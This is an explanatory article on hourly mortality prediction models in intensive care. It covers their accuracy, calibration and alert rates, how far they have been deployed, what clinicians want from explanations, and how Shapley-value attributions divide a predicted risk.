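# Explaining hourly mortality predictions in intensive care, and what clinicians can verify about them

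## What does an hourly mortality model compute, and how accurate is it?

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats patients whose organs are failing or may soon fail, and monitors them more closely than any other part of a hospital does. An hourly mortality model is a computer program that uses the resulting measurements to recalculate each patient's risk of death every hour. Developers build it with machine learning, so it derives its rules from the records of thousands of past patients whose outcomes are known. Many models also display an explanation next to the risk, usually a chart showing which measurements raised or lowered the estimate, and when.

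Such a chart can be consistent with everything a doctor knows about dying patients and still be wrong about how the program works. A program can also rank patients well by their risk of death even when its predicted percentages are wrong by a factor of ten.

### From one estimate to one an hour

Bedside monitors log heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation almost continuously. Nurses chart urine output and the patient's level of consciousness, and the laboratory returns blood results perhaps once or a few times a day. The drug pumps and the ventilator keep their own logs.

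Long before machine learning, intensive care doctors condensed this material into severity scores. The two best-known families are APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) and SAPS (Simplified Acute Physiology Score). They assign points for abnormal values, age and chronic disease, and a formula turns the total into a probability of dying in hospital. The classic versions use the first 24 hours in the unit and produce a single estimate. Cosgriff and Celi (2020), in *Exploiting temporal relationships in the prediction of mortality*, write that doctors use a predicted risk of death in treatment decisions and talks with families, while researchers and departments use it to adjust for how sick their patients were. A single early estimate suits comparisons between departments, because later measurements already reflect the care being compared, but it is mostly out of date for a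 patient on day six.

An hourly model takes as input a table with one row per variable and a new column each hour. With 44 variables, the table has 440 cells after ten hours and 3,168 after three days. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Real-Time Risk Prediction Model*, fill each cell with the value staff recorded within half an hour of the full hour, or the median if there are several. They also keep a second table that marks which cells hold a real measurement, and they track the time since the last measurement.

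Many cells start out empty because laboratory blood tests aren't done every hour. The common remedy is to carry the last value forward. If the laboratory reports a high lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) at 6 a.m. and the next result comes at noon, the 11 a.m. risk is based on a lactate five hours old. Zheng and colleagues mostly used linear interpolation, which draws a straight line between the earlier and later measurements. The interpolated 11 a.m. value would then depend on the noon result, which a program running at the bedside wouldn't have yet. Unless the researchers cut the data off at each prediction hour before interpolating, their accuracy figures are somewhat too good.

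The filled table then goes into one of two kinds of model. A recurrent neural network reads the columns in order and keeps a running summary of the patient, a list of numbers $h_t$ that it updates each hour from the previous summary and the new column $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad \text{risk}_t = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The most common type of recurrent network, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), adds "gates" that control how much of the old summary is kept at each update. During training, the developers label every past hour according to whether death followed within the chosen period, and an algorithm adjusts $f$, $w$ and $b$ until the predicted risks fit the labels.

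The other kind of model, boosted trees, adds together many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. Trees don't carry information from one hour to the next, so the developers have to supply the patient's history as inputs, such as the minimum, the mean and the change since yesterday. Trees can handle missing values without having them filled in first. *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)* gives this as a reason for choosing them, though for a model that uses only the first 24 hours.

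An hourly mortality model computes a patient's risk of death once an hour. *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* follows a man of over 90 who was back in intensive care two months after an earlier discharge. After one hour of data, the model put his risk of death at 19.2%, compared with an average of 13.2% for all patients. By the third hour his risk had passed 50%, which the researchers attribute to a low temperature and low oxygen saturation. He died of heart failure 65 hours after admission. Because he was picked as an example of a patient who died, his case can't show how often the predicted risk rises in the same way for patients who go home.

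### What the accuracy figures measure

Most papers lead with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Evaluations of hourly models often compare individual hours instead of patients, so one long stay can count hundreds of times.

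An AUROC means little without the prediction horizon, the period within which the predicted death would occur, because earlier deaths are easier to predict. Zheng and colleagues made all their predictions at the twelfth hour, on records from a Boston hospital (the public MIMIC-IV database), and changed only the horizon. The AUROC was 0.959 for death before the end of the first day, 0.929 by the end of the second, 0.901 by the end of the seventh, and 0.888 for death at any time in hospital.

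The same paper's discussion section mistakenly describes the 0.959 as a result for death in hospital, and compares it with an AUROC of 0.86 that other researchers had found for APACHE IV on that outcome. The paper's results table gives 0.888 for death in hospital (0.871 in a second, multi-hospital database), which is modestly higher than the APACHE IV figure, though the patients were different. The older scores' accuracy varies widely between places. SAPS 3 had an AUROC of 0.81 in Northern Europe and 0.69 in a later Danish test, both of which Zheng and colleagues cite.

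*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) makes a fairer comparison because it uses the same patients and outcome for both methods. Among patients with intracerebral haemorrhage, a general physiology score computed from the full first day (APS III) had an AUROC of 0.631 for death in hospital. The machine prediction reached 0.787 from two hours of records and 0.874 from twelve. A score designed for all intensive care patients probably performs worst within a single disease, so this gap may not be typical.

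A model's predicted risks should also agree with observed death rates, which is called calibration. The AUROC does not measure this, because it depends only on how patients are ranked. If a model divided all its risks by ten, its AUROC would stay the same, but a displayed 4% would mean 40%. *ICare-DT* (2026) describes a "digital twin" that forecasts the course of intensive care patients. Among 11,498 stays still in the unit after hour 48, its AUROC for death within the next 48 hours was a respectable 0.798. However, its average forecast was 0.23%, while 2.6% of the patients died, so a doctor who read the forecasts as risks of death would underestimate them about elevenfold on average. The paper attributes part of the gap to the model's construction, since each of its components counts a death only if it comes before some other event.

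### The Danish model of 2020

The first well-known explained model of this kind came from Denmark. Its developers took the records of four intensive care units in the Capital Region from 2011 to 2016 and used the Danish civil registration number to find out which patients were alive 90 days later. After exclusions they had 14,190 admissions of 11,492 patients, of whom 33.1% died within the 90 days. The model's 44 input features came from SAPS 3 variables. An LSTM took them as hourly inputs and recalculated the 90-day mortality risk each hour.

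The developers held back 20% of the data for testing. On those patients the AUROC was 0.73 at admission, 0.82 after 24 hours, 0.85 after 72 hours and 0.88 at discharge from the unit. They then tested the model on 6,748 admissions to a fifth Danish hospital, whose data were not used in training. There the AUROC rose less during the stay, from 0.75 to 0.83. They also reported good calibration.

The model became a reference point because of its display. The developers used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from the individual inputs, to show which features were driving a single patient's predicted risk at any moment of the stay. Cosgriff and Celi, in a commentary published with the paper, called these changing charts "perhaps their most interesting contribution". The developers wrote that the explanation lets a clinician see whether something in the patient's state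 or care is potentially actionable. Their study did not test this claim, because it was retrospective and no clinician treated a patient with the display in view.

Cosgriff and Celi asked what the prediction is for, and could think of two uses. A rising risk might make the team reconsider the treatment, for example by looking for another source of infection, or prompt a talk with the family about whether to continue aggressive care. They argued that a 90-day risk predicted at or near discharge from intensive care seems irrelevant to both uses. This objection matters because the model performed best at discharge. They also noted that the model's comparison with SAPS 3 was limited, because SAPS 3 predicts death in hospital rather than within 90 days.

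A later Danish model, trained on data from ten units with 37,355 admissions in all, estimated survival at several follow-up times instead of at a single horizon. Most other groups kept a single horizon but shortened it.

### Shorter horizons and higher figures

In *Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients*, Lim, Gim and colleagues (2024) describe iMORS, which they built at Seoul National University Hospital with the company VUNO. It predicts death within 24 hours from nine vital signs, 16 laboratory results, age, and three measures of elapsed time. It averages the output of one LSTM-based network and three boosted-tree models. In *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction*, Britsch, Britsch and colleagues (2025) describe a boosted-tree model, built for a hospital in Mannheim, that updates the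 risk once a day. They argue that an hourly risk would depend heavily on filled-in data, because many laboratory values arrive at most once a day.

| Model | Predicts death within | Recalculated | AUROC on the developers' data | AUROC on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish model (2020) | 90 days | hourly | 0.73 at admission, 0.88 at discharge | 0.75 at admission, 0.83 at discharge |
| iMORS (2024) | 24 hours | hourly | 0.964 | 0.870 to 0.890 |
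| Time-aware model of Zheng and Luo's group (2025) | 24 hours | hourly, tested every 4 hours | 0.936 and 0.919 | 0.85 and 0.83 |
| LGBM-48h, Mannheim (2025) | 48 hours | daily | 0.886 | 0.859 |

The difference between 0.73 and 0.964 in the table can't be read as progress, because the prediction horizons and the patients differ. Lim and colleagues excluded everyone who had refused life-sustaining treatment or had a do-not-resuscitate order. For patients who died, they kept only the last 24 hours. The test therefore compares the final day of patients who died with all the hours of those who survived. It omits, for example, a very ill patient 36 hours before death, who is hard to classify but for whom a model in live use would still have to produce a prediction.

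The reported confidence interval for iMORS, 0.963 to 0.965, is probably too narrow. Only 137 admissions in the internal test ended in death, and the calculation presumably treated each patient's many hourly samples as independent, which they are not.

The drop in performance on unfamiliar data is the more robust finding. The AUROC of iMORS fell by 7 to 9 points when the model was tested on two American databases and one from Amsterdam instead of data from Seoul. Zheng and colleagues added a mechanism for irregular time intervals to their network, but it did about as well as a plain LSTM on the hourly task (0.936 against 0.937 in one database, 0.919 against 0.915 in the other). Moving between the two databases reduced performance by far more than the choice of network could recover.

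iMORS was also less well calibrated outside its development site. Its expected calibration error, which summarizes the gaps between predicted and observed risk, was 0.146 at that site and 0.199 to 0.254 elsewhere. Lim and colleagues write that the model tended to underestimate risk, but underestimation alone cannot explain errors this large, because only about 1% of the samples preceded a death and predictions therefore could not be 15 points too low on average. The measure presumably weights the risk bands in some unusual way. Clinicians should not read the iMORS output as a percentage until their hospital has recalibrated it on its own patients.

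At least one study has made a like-for-like comparison between daily predictions and the older scores. The hospital in Mannheim already recorded SAPS II every day, so Britsch and colleagues could test it on the same 48-hour outcome as their model. Their model had an AUROC of 0.886, against 0.773 for SAPS II and 0.719 for SOFA, a score of organ failure. Some of the new models' advantage must come from recalculation alone, but here SAPS II was also recalculated and still performed clearly worse.

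Some models in this field score lower. *Rolling Day-Wise Mortality Prediction in Critically Ill Patients With AKI on CRRT* (2026) covers patients on continuous dialysis, who are all severely ill, so it is harder to distinguish those who will die from those who will survive. Adding pressure signals from the dialysis machine to the usual records raised the AUROC from 0.717 to 0.766, but the researchers say the system isn't ready for standalone decision support.

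### What an alert is worth

A hospital that wants alerts has to pick a threshold, and the model then notifies staff whenever the risk exceeds it. Sensitivity is the share of hours before a death that trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of all other hours that stay silent. What matters to the nurse who walks to the bed is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that a death actually follows within the horizon. It depends on both, and on the proportion $p$ of hours that precede a death:

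$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

In a 20-bed unit, an hourly model makes 480 predictions a day. If 2% of them precede a death within 24 hours, which is about what Zheng and colleagues found (2.2% and 1.8% in their two databases), that is 9.6 predictions. With a sensitivity of 80%, about 8 of these trigger an alert. With a specificity of 90%, about 47 of the other 470 predictions also trigger one. Staff therefore get about 55 alerts a day, and the PPV is 14%. For half the alerts to be true at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to about 98.4%.

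Even the 8 true alerts are less useful than they seem, because most repeat an earlier alert about the same patient, who may well already have the staff's attention. One death can account for 24 hourly predictions, so 9.6 a day correspond to one death every two and a half days. False alerts will also cluster in a few very sick survivors. Silencing repeats would considerably reduce the number of alerts, but the system would need a rule for when a repeat adds new information.

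The published alert rates are similar. At a sensitivity of 89.1%, iMORS produced 2.3 alarms per bed per day in Seoul, or about 47 a day for 20 beds. On the American multi-hospital data, the rate more than quadrupled to just under 10 per bed per day. Lim and colleagues call this acceptable and expect no added alarm fatigue. Britsch and colleagues considered a threshold that would give 2.9 alarms a day across a ten-bed unit and called that rate unacceptably high. The two groups' views of what staff will tolerate differ by more than a factor of ten, and neither group asked the staff in these studies.

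The Mannheim group used two thresholds. The lower one, a predicted risk of 2.1%, catches 85.7% of the days that precede a death, with a PPV of 13.7%. The upper one, 20%, catches only 43.7% of those days but has a PPV of 45.2%. These values come from data in which 4.5% of days preceded a death. In a unit with fewer deaths, the same thresholds would give more false alerts for each true one.

### Which models are in use

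According to their publications, the four models in the table have been tested only retrospectively, on old records. This is typical of the field. Berkhout, van Wijngaarden and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalization of Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Intensive Care Unit*, reviewed 1,263 studies published up to June 2024. Of these, 1,238 had not gone beyond developing and validating a model, and their most common aim was predicting mortality (403 studies). The other 25 had brought a model into a working clinical environment, but none of them was about predicting mortality. Five of the 25 were silent trials, in which the model runs on live patients but the treating staff don't see its output.

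At least one mortality model has since entered clinical use. The Korean Ministry of Food and Drug Safety has approved VC-MORS, made by the Korean company AITRICS, for use in intensive care. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a score from 0 to 100 for the risk of death within the next six hours, updated whenever new data enter the record. The screen shows the current score, its trend, the alarm history and relevant individual measurements. The description does not mention attributions, which are numbers for how much each input contributed to the score.

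In a study of the system's deployment by Kim and colleagues, its sensitivity was 0.551 at the chosen alert threshold, so it missed nearly half of the cases it should have flagged. We don't know whether the system saves lives. Lee and colleagues, some of whom work for AITRICS, estimate that it would be cost-effective, but they had no data on its effect on deaths. They assumed a 15% reduction, taken from research on specialist staffing and remote monitoring of intensive care, among the patients whom the system flags correctly. They say that their result is not direct evidence of lower mortality.

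Hospitals have more experience with deterioration scores on ordinary wards, which is easily mistaken for experience with intensive care models. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), for example, uses a few vital signs to find ward patients who are getting worse. Lim and colleagues used it as their main comparison for iMORS, but it is a rather weak comparison because nearly every intensive care patient would cause concern on a ward. A Danish model in *Development of a dynamic prediction model* used data from 852,620 patients outside intensive care and predicts either death in hospital or an unplanned transfer to the ICU, and the second outcome doesn't apply to patients who are already there.

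The closest thing to a live test of mortality prediction comes from surgery. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports on a model for surgical inpatients that ran on real-time data inside a hospital's electronic record system. The full version used 58 features and had an AUROC of 0.925. The version that ran in the record system used 32 features and had an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.814 for the anaesthetists' standard grading of patients' fitness for surgery.

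## What do intensive care clinicians ask of such a score?

Several research teams have asked intensive care nurses and doctors what they would want to know about a prediction. The samples are small and only two of the studies concern a mortality model, but the clinicians' requests are broadly similar.

### Whom the researchers asked

*A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020) reports on three focus groups with 21 nurses and doctors who treat critically ill children in Pittsburgh. The participants criticised five prototype screens for a model that predicts death in hospital. Each screen showed the predicted risk, a chart of SHAP attributions and the raw measurements behind them. The model's AUROC of 0.94 is inflated because the records of children who died stopped 24 hours before death, while the survivors'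 records continued until discharge, when most were presumably well. This hardly matters for a study of screens, and Barda and colleagues did not try to build the best possible model.

The second mortality study is a survey. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, recruited 32 American clinicians through a freelancing website. Of these, 25 were nurses and three were doctors, and they didn't need intensive care experience to take part. The model reads a patient's free-text admission note and predicts once whether the patient will die in hospital, so it isn't an hourly model. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

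- highlights from LIME, a method that alters or removes words in the note and records how the prediction changes
- highlights based on attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that control how strongly it draws on each word
- the three most similar past patients with the predicted outcome
- a short written list of reasons for and against the prediction

The remaining studies used other tools. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six intensive care and four emergency clinicians at a Toronto children's hospital. The intensive care staff were asked to imagine an alarm for imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they hadn't been worried about. Members of the same group later interviewed 16 people, ten of them doctors, about a four-month-old baby on a ventilator. A simulated model gave the baby a 60% chance of managing without the breathing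 tube. The interviewers then showed participants seven displays explaining the prediction, two of which contradicted each other.

In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), Clark, Wragg and colleagues ran two group interviews of about 35 minutes with four nurses and three resident doctors in Bristol. In *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (2026), Jung, Zerlik and colleagues showed four resident doctors and four nurses at a German university hospital mock-ups of a system that recommends ventilator settings. For *INSIGHTS* (2026), researchers interviewed only three intensive care clinicians about example predictions from a heart-rate model.

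Volunteers for such interviews aren't typical staff. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose people who already knew machine-learning tools, and the four doctors in Jung's study had helped develop the system they were judging. None of the participants was judging a mortality model in use on their own patients, so they described what they expected to need.

### Six questions

| What clinicians ask | Can an attribution answer it? | What else they need |
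|---|---|---|
| Which data went in, and are they current? | Partly | Raw values with the time of each measurement |
| What changed since the last score? | Yes, if it describes the change | The trend in the risk |
| How certain is it? | No | Calibration results and a range for the estimate |
| Does it apply to this patient? | Partly | A description of the training patients and of what the model leaves out |
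| What could we do about it? | No | Evidence about treatments |
| When has it been wrong? | No | A record of errors, preferably from the same unit |

The Pittsburgh staff repeatedly checked the raw numbers, using the graphs of laboratory results and vital signs to investigate values that looked like errors. When the chart listed "Cr change from min > 0.35" as the main reason for a prediction, they wanted to see the current creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), the lowest earlier value and the size of the rise. The German doctors likewise chose the most detailed of three input lists, which gave each value and when staff had recorded it.

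If the model carries values forward, such a list would show that the lactate result was five hours old. An attribution chart would show only that lactate raised the predicted risk. The chart can still help clinicians choose which inputs to check for mistakes, because a false potassium result matters only if the prediction depends on it.

One Bristol doctor said, "It's all about the trend". The Pittsburgh groups thought a patient whose predicted risk had been high for days might worry them less than one with a lower risk that had just risen. The intensive care clinicians in Tonekaboni's study asked to see the change in the patient's state that had led to the prediction. The usual attribution chart instead shows why the patient's risk differs from a reference, such as the average patient's risk.

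Suppose the average risk is 8%. At 10 a.m. a patient's risk is 21%, because age adds 9 percentage points to the average, lactate adds 3 and blood pressure adds 1. An hour later the risk is 27%, with blood pressure now adding 7 points and the other contributions unchanged. Age is still the largest contribution at 11 a.m., although blood pressure accounts for the whole rise. Subtracting the earlier contributions from the later ones would answer the clinicians' question of what changed, provided the method measures both against the same reference.

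Certainty is harder to display. A 30% risk of death already expresses uncertainty, since seven in ten such patients should survive. Clinicians who ask how certain the model is are asking about the estimate itself, such as whether it could as easily have been 10% or 50%. Tonekaboni and colleagues trace this second uncertainty to the model's parameters and to noisy or missing measurements. Attributions show neither source, so two patients can have the same attribution chart even if one resembles thousands of patients in the training data and the other resembles none.

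Future users of the German ventilator system picked only two of 17 candidate explanations for the main screen: the certainty of the recommendation and a warning about unusual input values. The mock-up shows certainty as a traffic light with a percentage, but Jung and colleagues designed it independently of any method for calculating that percentage. A hospital would have to check the percentage against outcomes, as it would the predicted risk.

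An attribution can help clinicians judge whether a prediction applies to the patient in the bed, as an example from the Pittsburgh groups shows. A low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures consciousness, can be the main reason for a high predicted risk. If the child is sedated and paralysed, the drugs explain the low score, and staff said the prediction would then concern them less. They can adjust for sedation in this way only if the screen shows that the coma score drove the prediction. It's less clear that the adjustment improves the estimate. The training data presumably included many sedated children, and if they died more often than unsedated children, a low coma score could be a useful warning even under sedation.

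Attributions cannot show the importance of information that was never an input to the model. The Bristol staff insisted on looking at the patient from the end of the bed because delirium, for example, shows up poorly in the data. They also pointed out that a blood pressure of 120/80 is abnormal for some patients. In the later Toronto interviews, participants asked whether the training data had included patients like the baby, who had a rare genetic condition.

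Nurses in Pittsburgh asked for information that would let them intervene, or at least justify calling a doctor. A chart with lactate at the top shows how the prediction depends on the recorded value. It doesn't show how a treatment would affect the patient, though it may look like advice to lower the lactate. One of the German doctors, shown a ranking of the most influential inputs, wrote: "Which consequences should be drawn?" Direct recommendations had critics too. A Bristol doctor was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and feared that three suggested options would crowd out a fourth.

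Clinicians sometimes can't act on a prediction. *Clinical problem selection for machine learning-based clinical decision support* (Vinnakota, Hodgman and Ehrmann, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a patient recovering from septic shock for whom a model predicts the need for a breathing tube within 48 hours. The patient looks well, staff already record vital signs every hour, and nobody would intubate because of a prediction alone, so even near-perfect accuracy wouldn't change the care. Mortality alerts probably have this problem more often, because a prediction of death doesn't indicate which organ will fail.

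Participants in the later Toronto study asked most consistently about the model's record on patients in their own unit. Regulatory approval reassured only some of them. Tonekaboni's interviewees expected to learn the model's weaknesses through use, until they had "a sense of when it's working and when it's limited". This would be slow with mortality alerts. In the 20-bed unit of the earlier example, about one patient dies every two and a half days, so a doctor who is present a quarter of the time would see about 36 deaths a year, many of them expected. Most alerts would not precede a death within 24 hours, and the doctor couldn't tell which of those were false and which had led to treatment that saved the patient. Someone therefore has to count alerts and outcomes across the whole unit, ideally in a silent trial, before staff rely on the score.

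### Who wants how much, and who has time to read it

Nurses and doctors differed most clearly over detail. In Pittsburgh, nurses tended to prefer a simple, fixed chart, and doctors preferred one they could explore. Doctors hoped it would help them decide which patients to see first, while nurses wanted to hear about important changes. The German nurses thought the main screen was enough and doubted that nursing staff would use the ranking of influential inputs, and one wrote "More is less." However, these nurses were seeing the system for the first time, while the doctors had already worked on it for a while, so familiarity may explain part of the difference.

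Hou and Wang's participants, mostly nurses, generally wanted more highlighted words and more reasons, but they were answering a paid online survey and had no patients waiting.

There is little evidence on whether senior and junior clinicians want different things from a score. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, an interview study, a senior nurse said that junior staff need explanations more because they are still learning, but only two participants mentioned experience. In Tonekaboni's interviews, the clinicians who welcomed a model as a "failsafe" were mostly junior. A senior intensive care clinician wanted to see the equation and its weights, unless that was too much detail to be helpful.

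These samples include few consultants, the senior specialists who lead a unit's care. The Bristol interviews included none because of staffing problems, and all the German doctors were residents. We therefore know least about what consultants want from a score, even though they usually lead the talks with families in which Cosgriff and Celi envisaged using the prediction.

A complete explanation of an hourly model is too long to read at the bedside, because after three days a separate attribution for each variable at each hour would run to thousands of numbers. At 55 alerts a day, as in the earlier example, spending even two minutes on each explanation would take staff almost two hours a day. The Bristol staff wanted a very short summary, with details on request, inside software they already use. Two of the doctors liked the idea of grouping the reasons by organ system, and one of them already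 sorts patients' problems that way.

The clinicians in Tonekaboni's study saw little use in being shown similar past patients in intensive care, where they lack the time to compare cases. That answer may exaggerate the time pressure clinicians face when using a mortality score. They have only minutes to respond to a cardiac arrest alarm, but can often leave a 48-hour forecast until the ward round. Hou and Wang's participants similarly favoured highlights for urgent work and written reasons for calmer phases of care.

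### The favourite explanation came from a different model

Of the 32 participants in Hou and Wang's survey, 15 preferred written reasons as an explanation, 12 preferred the LIME highlights, and none ranked the attention highlights first. Eighteen agreed that the written reasons increased their confidence.

But those reasons came from GPT-4, a general-purpose language model, and not from the mortality model. Hou and Wang gave GPT-4 the admission note and the predicted outcome and asked for the top three reasons for and against. GPT-4 had no access to how the mortality model had reached its prediction, so it could write a medically sensible case for the predicted outcome whatever that model had relied on. The result is a plausible explanation, but not necessarily a faithful one.

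The attention highlights were the only explanation taken directly from inside the mortality model. They marked words such as "of" and "with", and 21 participants complained that the highlights had little to do with the outcome. Attention weights are a doubtful guide to what a model depends on, so the complaint doesn't prove that the model relied on the wrong words. The model's reported score corresponds to about 87.9% correct predictions, which is lower than the 89.6% achieved by predicting survival for every patient in the test set. Hou and Wang also checked the examples beforehand to exclude obviously incorrect or irrelevant explanations, so participants rated a favourable selection.

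A model is most useful when it detects something the doctor has missed, and its explanation should then surprise the doctor. Doctors may understandably still prefer explanations that agree with their own view. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth".

The two contradictory displays in Toronto tested how people handle a surprise. Many participants didn't notice the contradiction. When interviewers pointed it out, some assumed the model was drawing on something they didn't know, while others trusted their medical knowledge and rejected the wrong display. Years of experience didn't predict how a participant would respond.

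Clinicians' stated preferences are therefore weak evidence of what would help them. The interviews and surveys recorded opinions, and only an experiment that compares decisions with and without the display can show whether patients would be better off. More trust is a benefit only when the prediction is reliable, and the effect of explanations on trust is uncertain. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, in which explanations raised clinicians' trust in some studies and had no effect or lowered it in others.

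### Do clinicians need explanations at all?

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, *Critical Care*, 2024) argues both sides of the question. It starts from a survey in which 71% of intensive care professionals either disagreed that AI can be used reliably in their decisions or were unsure.

In favour of explanations, they write that doctors who must answer for a decision may be paralysed by a recommendation they can't understand. Explanations can also reveal that a model relies on the wrong thing. Deasy and colleagues built a mortality model from a large American intensive care database without selecting the variables first, and a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. If a hospital changed its arrangements for religious visits, the predictions could go wrong even though the patients were no different.

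Abgrall and colleagues, by contrast, note that doctors prescribe paracetamol without fully understanding how it works, and decide whom to admit to intensive care partly by intuition. Explanations of complex models are often wrong or incomplete, and seem to make users worse at spotting a model's major errors. If a tool has been shown to work, an explanation may not be worth these drawbacks. Their example is the Hypotension Prediction Index, which forecasts low blood pressure during surgery from the shape of the arterial pressure wave, and whose output has no simple physiological explanation.

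These comparisons don't carry over well to mortality models. Doctors can rely on paracetamol because there is evidence that it works, but no mortality model described so far has comparable evidence of benefit. An anaesthetist can check many forecasts of low blood pressure during surgery because it either occurs within minutes or doesn't, at least when nobody treats the patient first. Forecasts of death in intensive care are harder to check this way because deaths are rarer and come later.

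The priest's visit is a strong reason to examine a model, but a reviewer can do that once, before the hospital installs it, by checking which inputs matter across thousands of patients. Nurses then don't have to find the same problem again at the bedside with every alert.

The best reply to the demand for bedside explanations comes from the later Toronto interviews. Nearly all participants wanted to know how the model had computed its prediction, but many were just curious, and their decision about the baby didn't depend on the answer. The researchers concluded that clinicians can make reasonable decisions with an unexplained model, and that details of its performance in their own setting might help them more than an explanation would. Some participants, however, said they would never accept a black box. Abgrall and colleagues take a position fairly similar to the researchers'. They call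 explainability neither sufficient nor strictly indispensable, and it takes up one line in their list of ten topics that clinicians should know about a model. Other topics include where the data came from, how the model performed in real clinical settings and when it performs worse.

Performance figures describe groups of patients, so a doctor can't use them to tell whether one patient's high risk tonight comes from a slipped sensor or from a coma score taken under sedation. For that, the doctor needs to see the inputs and an accurate account of how each one influenced the prediction. An inaccurate account can be worse than none, because the doctor may dismiss a correct warning if the display attributes it to the wrong measurement.

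## How is one hour's risk divided among variables and hours?

An attribution method divides one prediction among the model's inputs. For an hourly mortality model, the result is a table laid out like the patient's record, with a row for each variable and a column for each hour. If the cell for lactate at 14:00 contains 0.03, the method attributes three percentage points of the predicted risk to that value. These numbers are called time-step attributions. An hour later, the model makes a new prediction, which gets its own table with one more column.

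Thousands of numbers are already too many to read at the bedside, and some models produce far more. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) uses a model that predicts circulatory failure from 231 variables every five minutes, so a week's record has 465,696 cells. Tables for every prediction in that week would contain about 470 million numbers in total, counting only the cells up to the time of each prediction. Clinicians therefore see a summary, and somebody has decided which cells to add up and which to leave out.

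### Two inputs and four risks

Take an invented patient with two abnormal inputs, a raised lactate and a vasopressor (a drug that narrows the blood vessels to raise blood pressure). Suppose the model gives these risks:

| Raised lactate | Vasopressor | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.05 |
| yes | no | 0.15 |
| no | yes | 0.10 |
| yes | yes | 0.40 |

The patient has both, so the total to divide is 0.35. Lactate alone adds 0.10 and the vasopressor alone adds 0.05. The remaining 0.20 appears only when both are present and doesn't obviously belong to either. Attribution methods differ mostly in how they handle this 0.20.

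Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a shared reward among players. The method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds. If lactate comes first, it adds 0.10 and the vasopressor then adds 0.25. If the vasopressor comes first, it adds 0.05 and lactate then adds 0.30. The averages are 0.20 for lactate and 0.15 for the vasopressor, which sum to the total of 0.35. The 0.20 that arises only when both inputs are present is split equally between them.

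For a set $N$ of $n$ inputs, the value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$v(S)$ is the risk the model predicts when the inputs in $S$ have the patient's values and all the others have been "removed". The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, applies this formula to machine-learning models. The Danish model's display uses SHAP.

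In an hourly record, each cell can be a player. *DynSHAP* (Anokhina, Jürß and Liò, 2026) sets up the calculation this way for models that predict survival from repeated clinic visits. A record with 440 cells has $2^{440}$ possible combinations, a 133-digit number, so no computer can work through them all. Software estimates the values from a sample of combinations and often reduces the number of players as well. TimeSHAP merges the oldest hours into one block, and WindowSHAP groups neighbouring hours into windows.

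*DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) first treats the whole history of each variable as a single player, then splits only the histories with large values into shorter and shorter intervals. This reduced computing time by 41 to 80% on simulated data and on records of liver disease and breast cancer, though Nguyen and Guilloux didn't try it on intensive care data. If a variable raised the risk on Monday and lowered it by the same amount on Tuesday, its overall value would be near zero, and the method might never calculate separate values for the two days.

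Some papers use similar terms for a different kind of explanation. *Explainable machine learning for predicting ICU mortality in myocardial infarction patients* (Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu, 2025) reports "time-resolved" Shapley values for a boosted-tree model. Its inputs are the mean and standard deviation of each measurement from admission until 6, 12, 18 or 24 hours before the event. The values therefore show how the ranking of variables across a group of patients changes as death approaches, but not which hour's blood pressure mattered for one patient. Clinicians at the bedside also can't know when a patient's last six hours have begun.

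### What the patient is compared with

A model with 44 inputs can't run on 43, so "removing" lactate means replacing its value with the one from a reference input. *Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (2026) describes attribution as the difference between a patient's risk and the risk of a reference individual.

The choice of reference patient can change how the risk is divided. Suppose the reference patient is already on a vasopressor. The comparison then starts at 0.10 instead of 0.05, and our patient differs from the reference only in lactate, so lactate gets the whole 0.30 and the vasopressor gets nothing. The model and our patient haven't changed, and both sets of numbers are correct. But a doctor who reads "vasopressor: 0" will probably conclude, wrongly, that the model ignores vasopressors.

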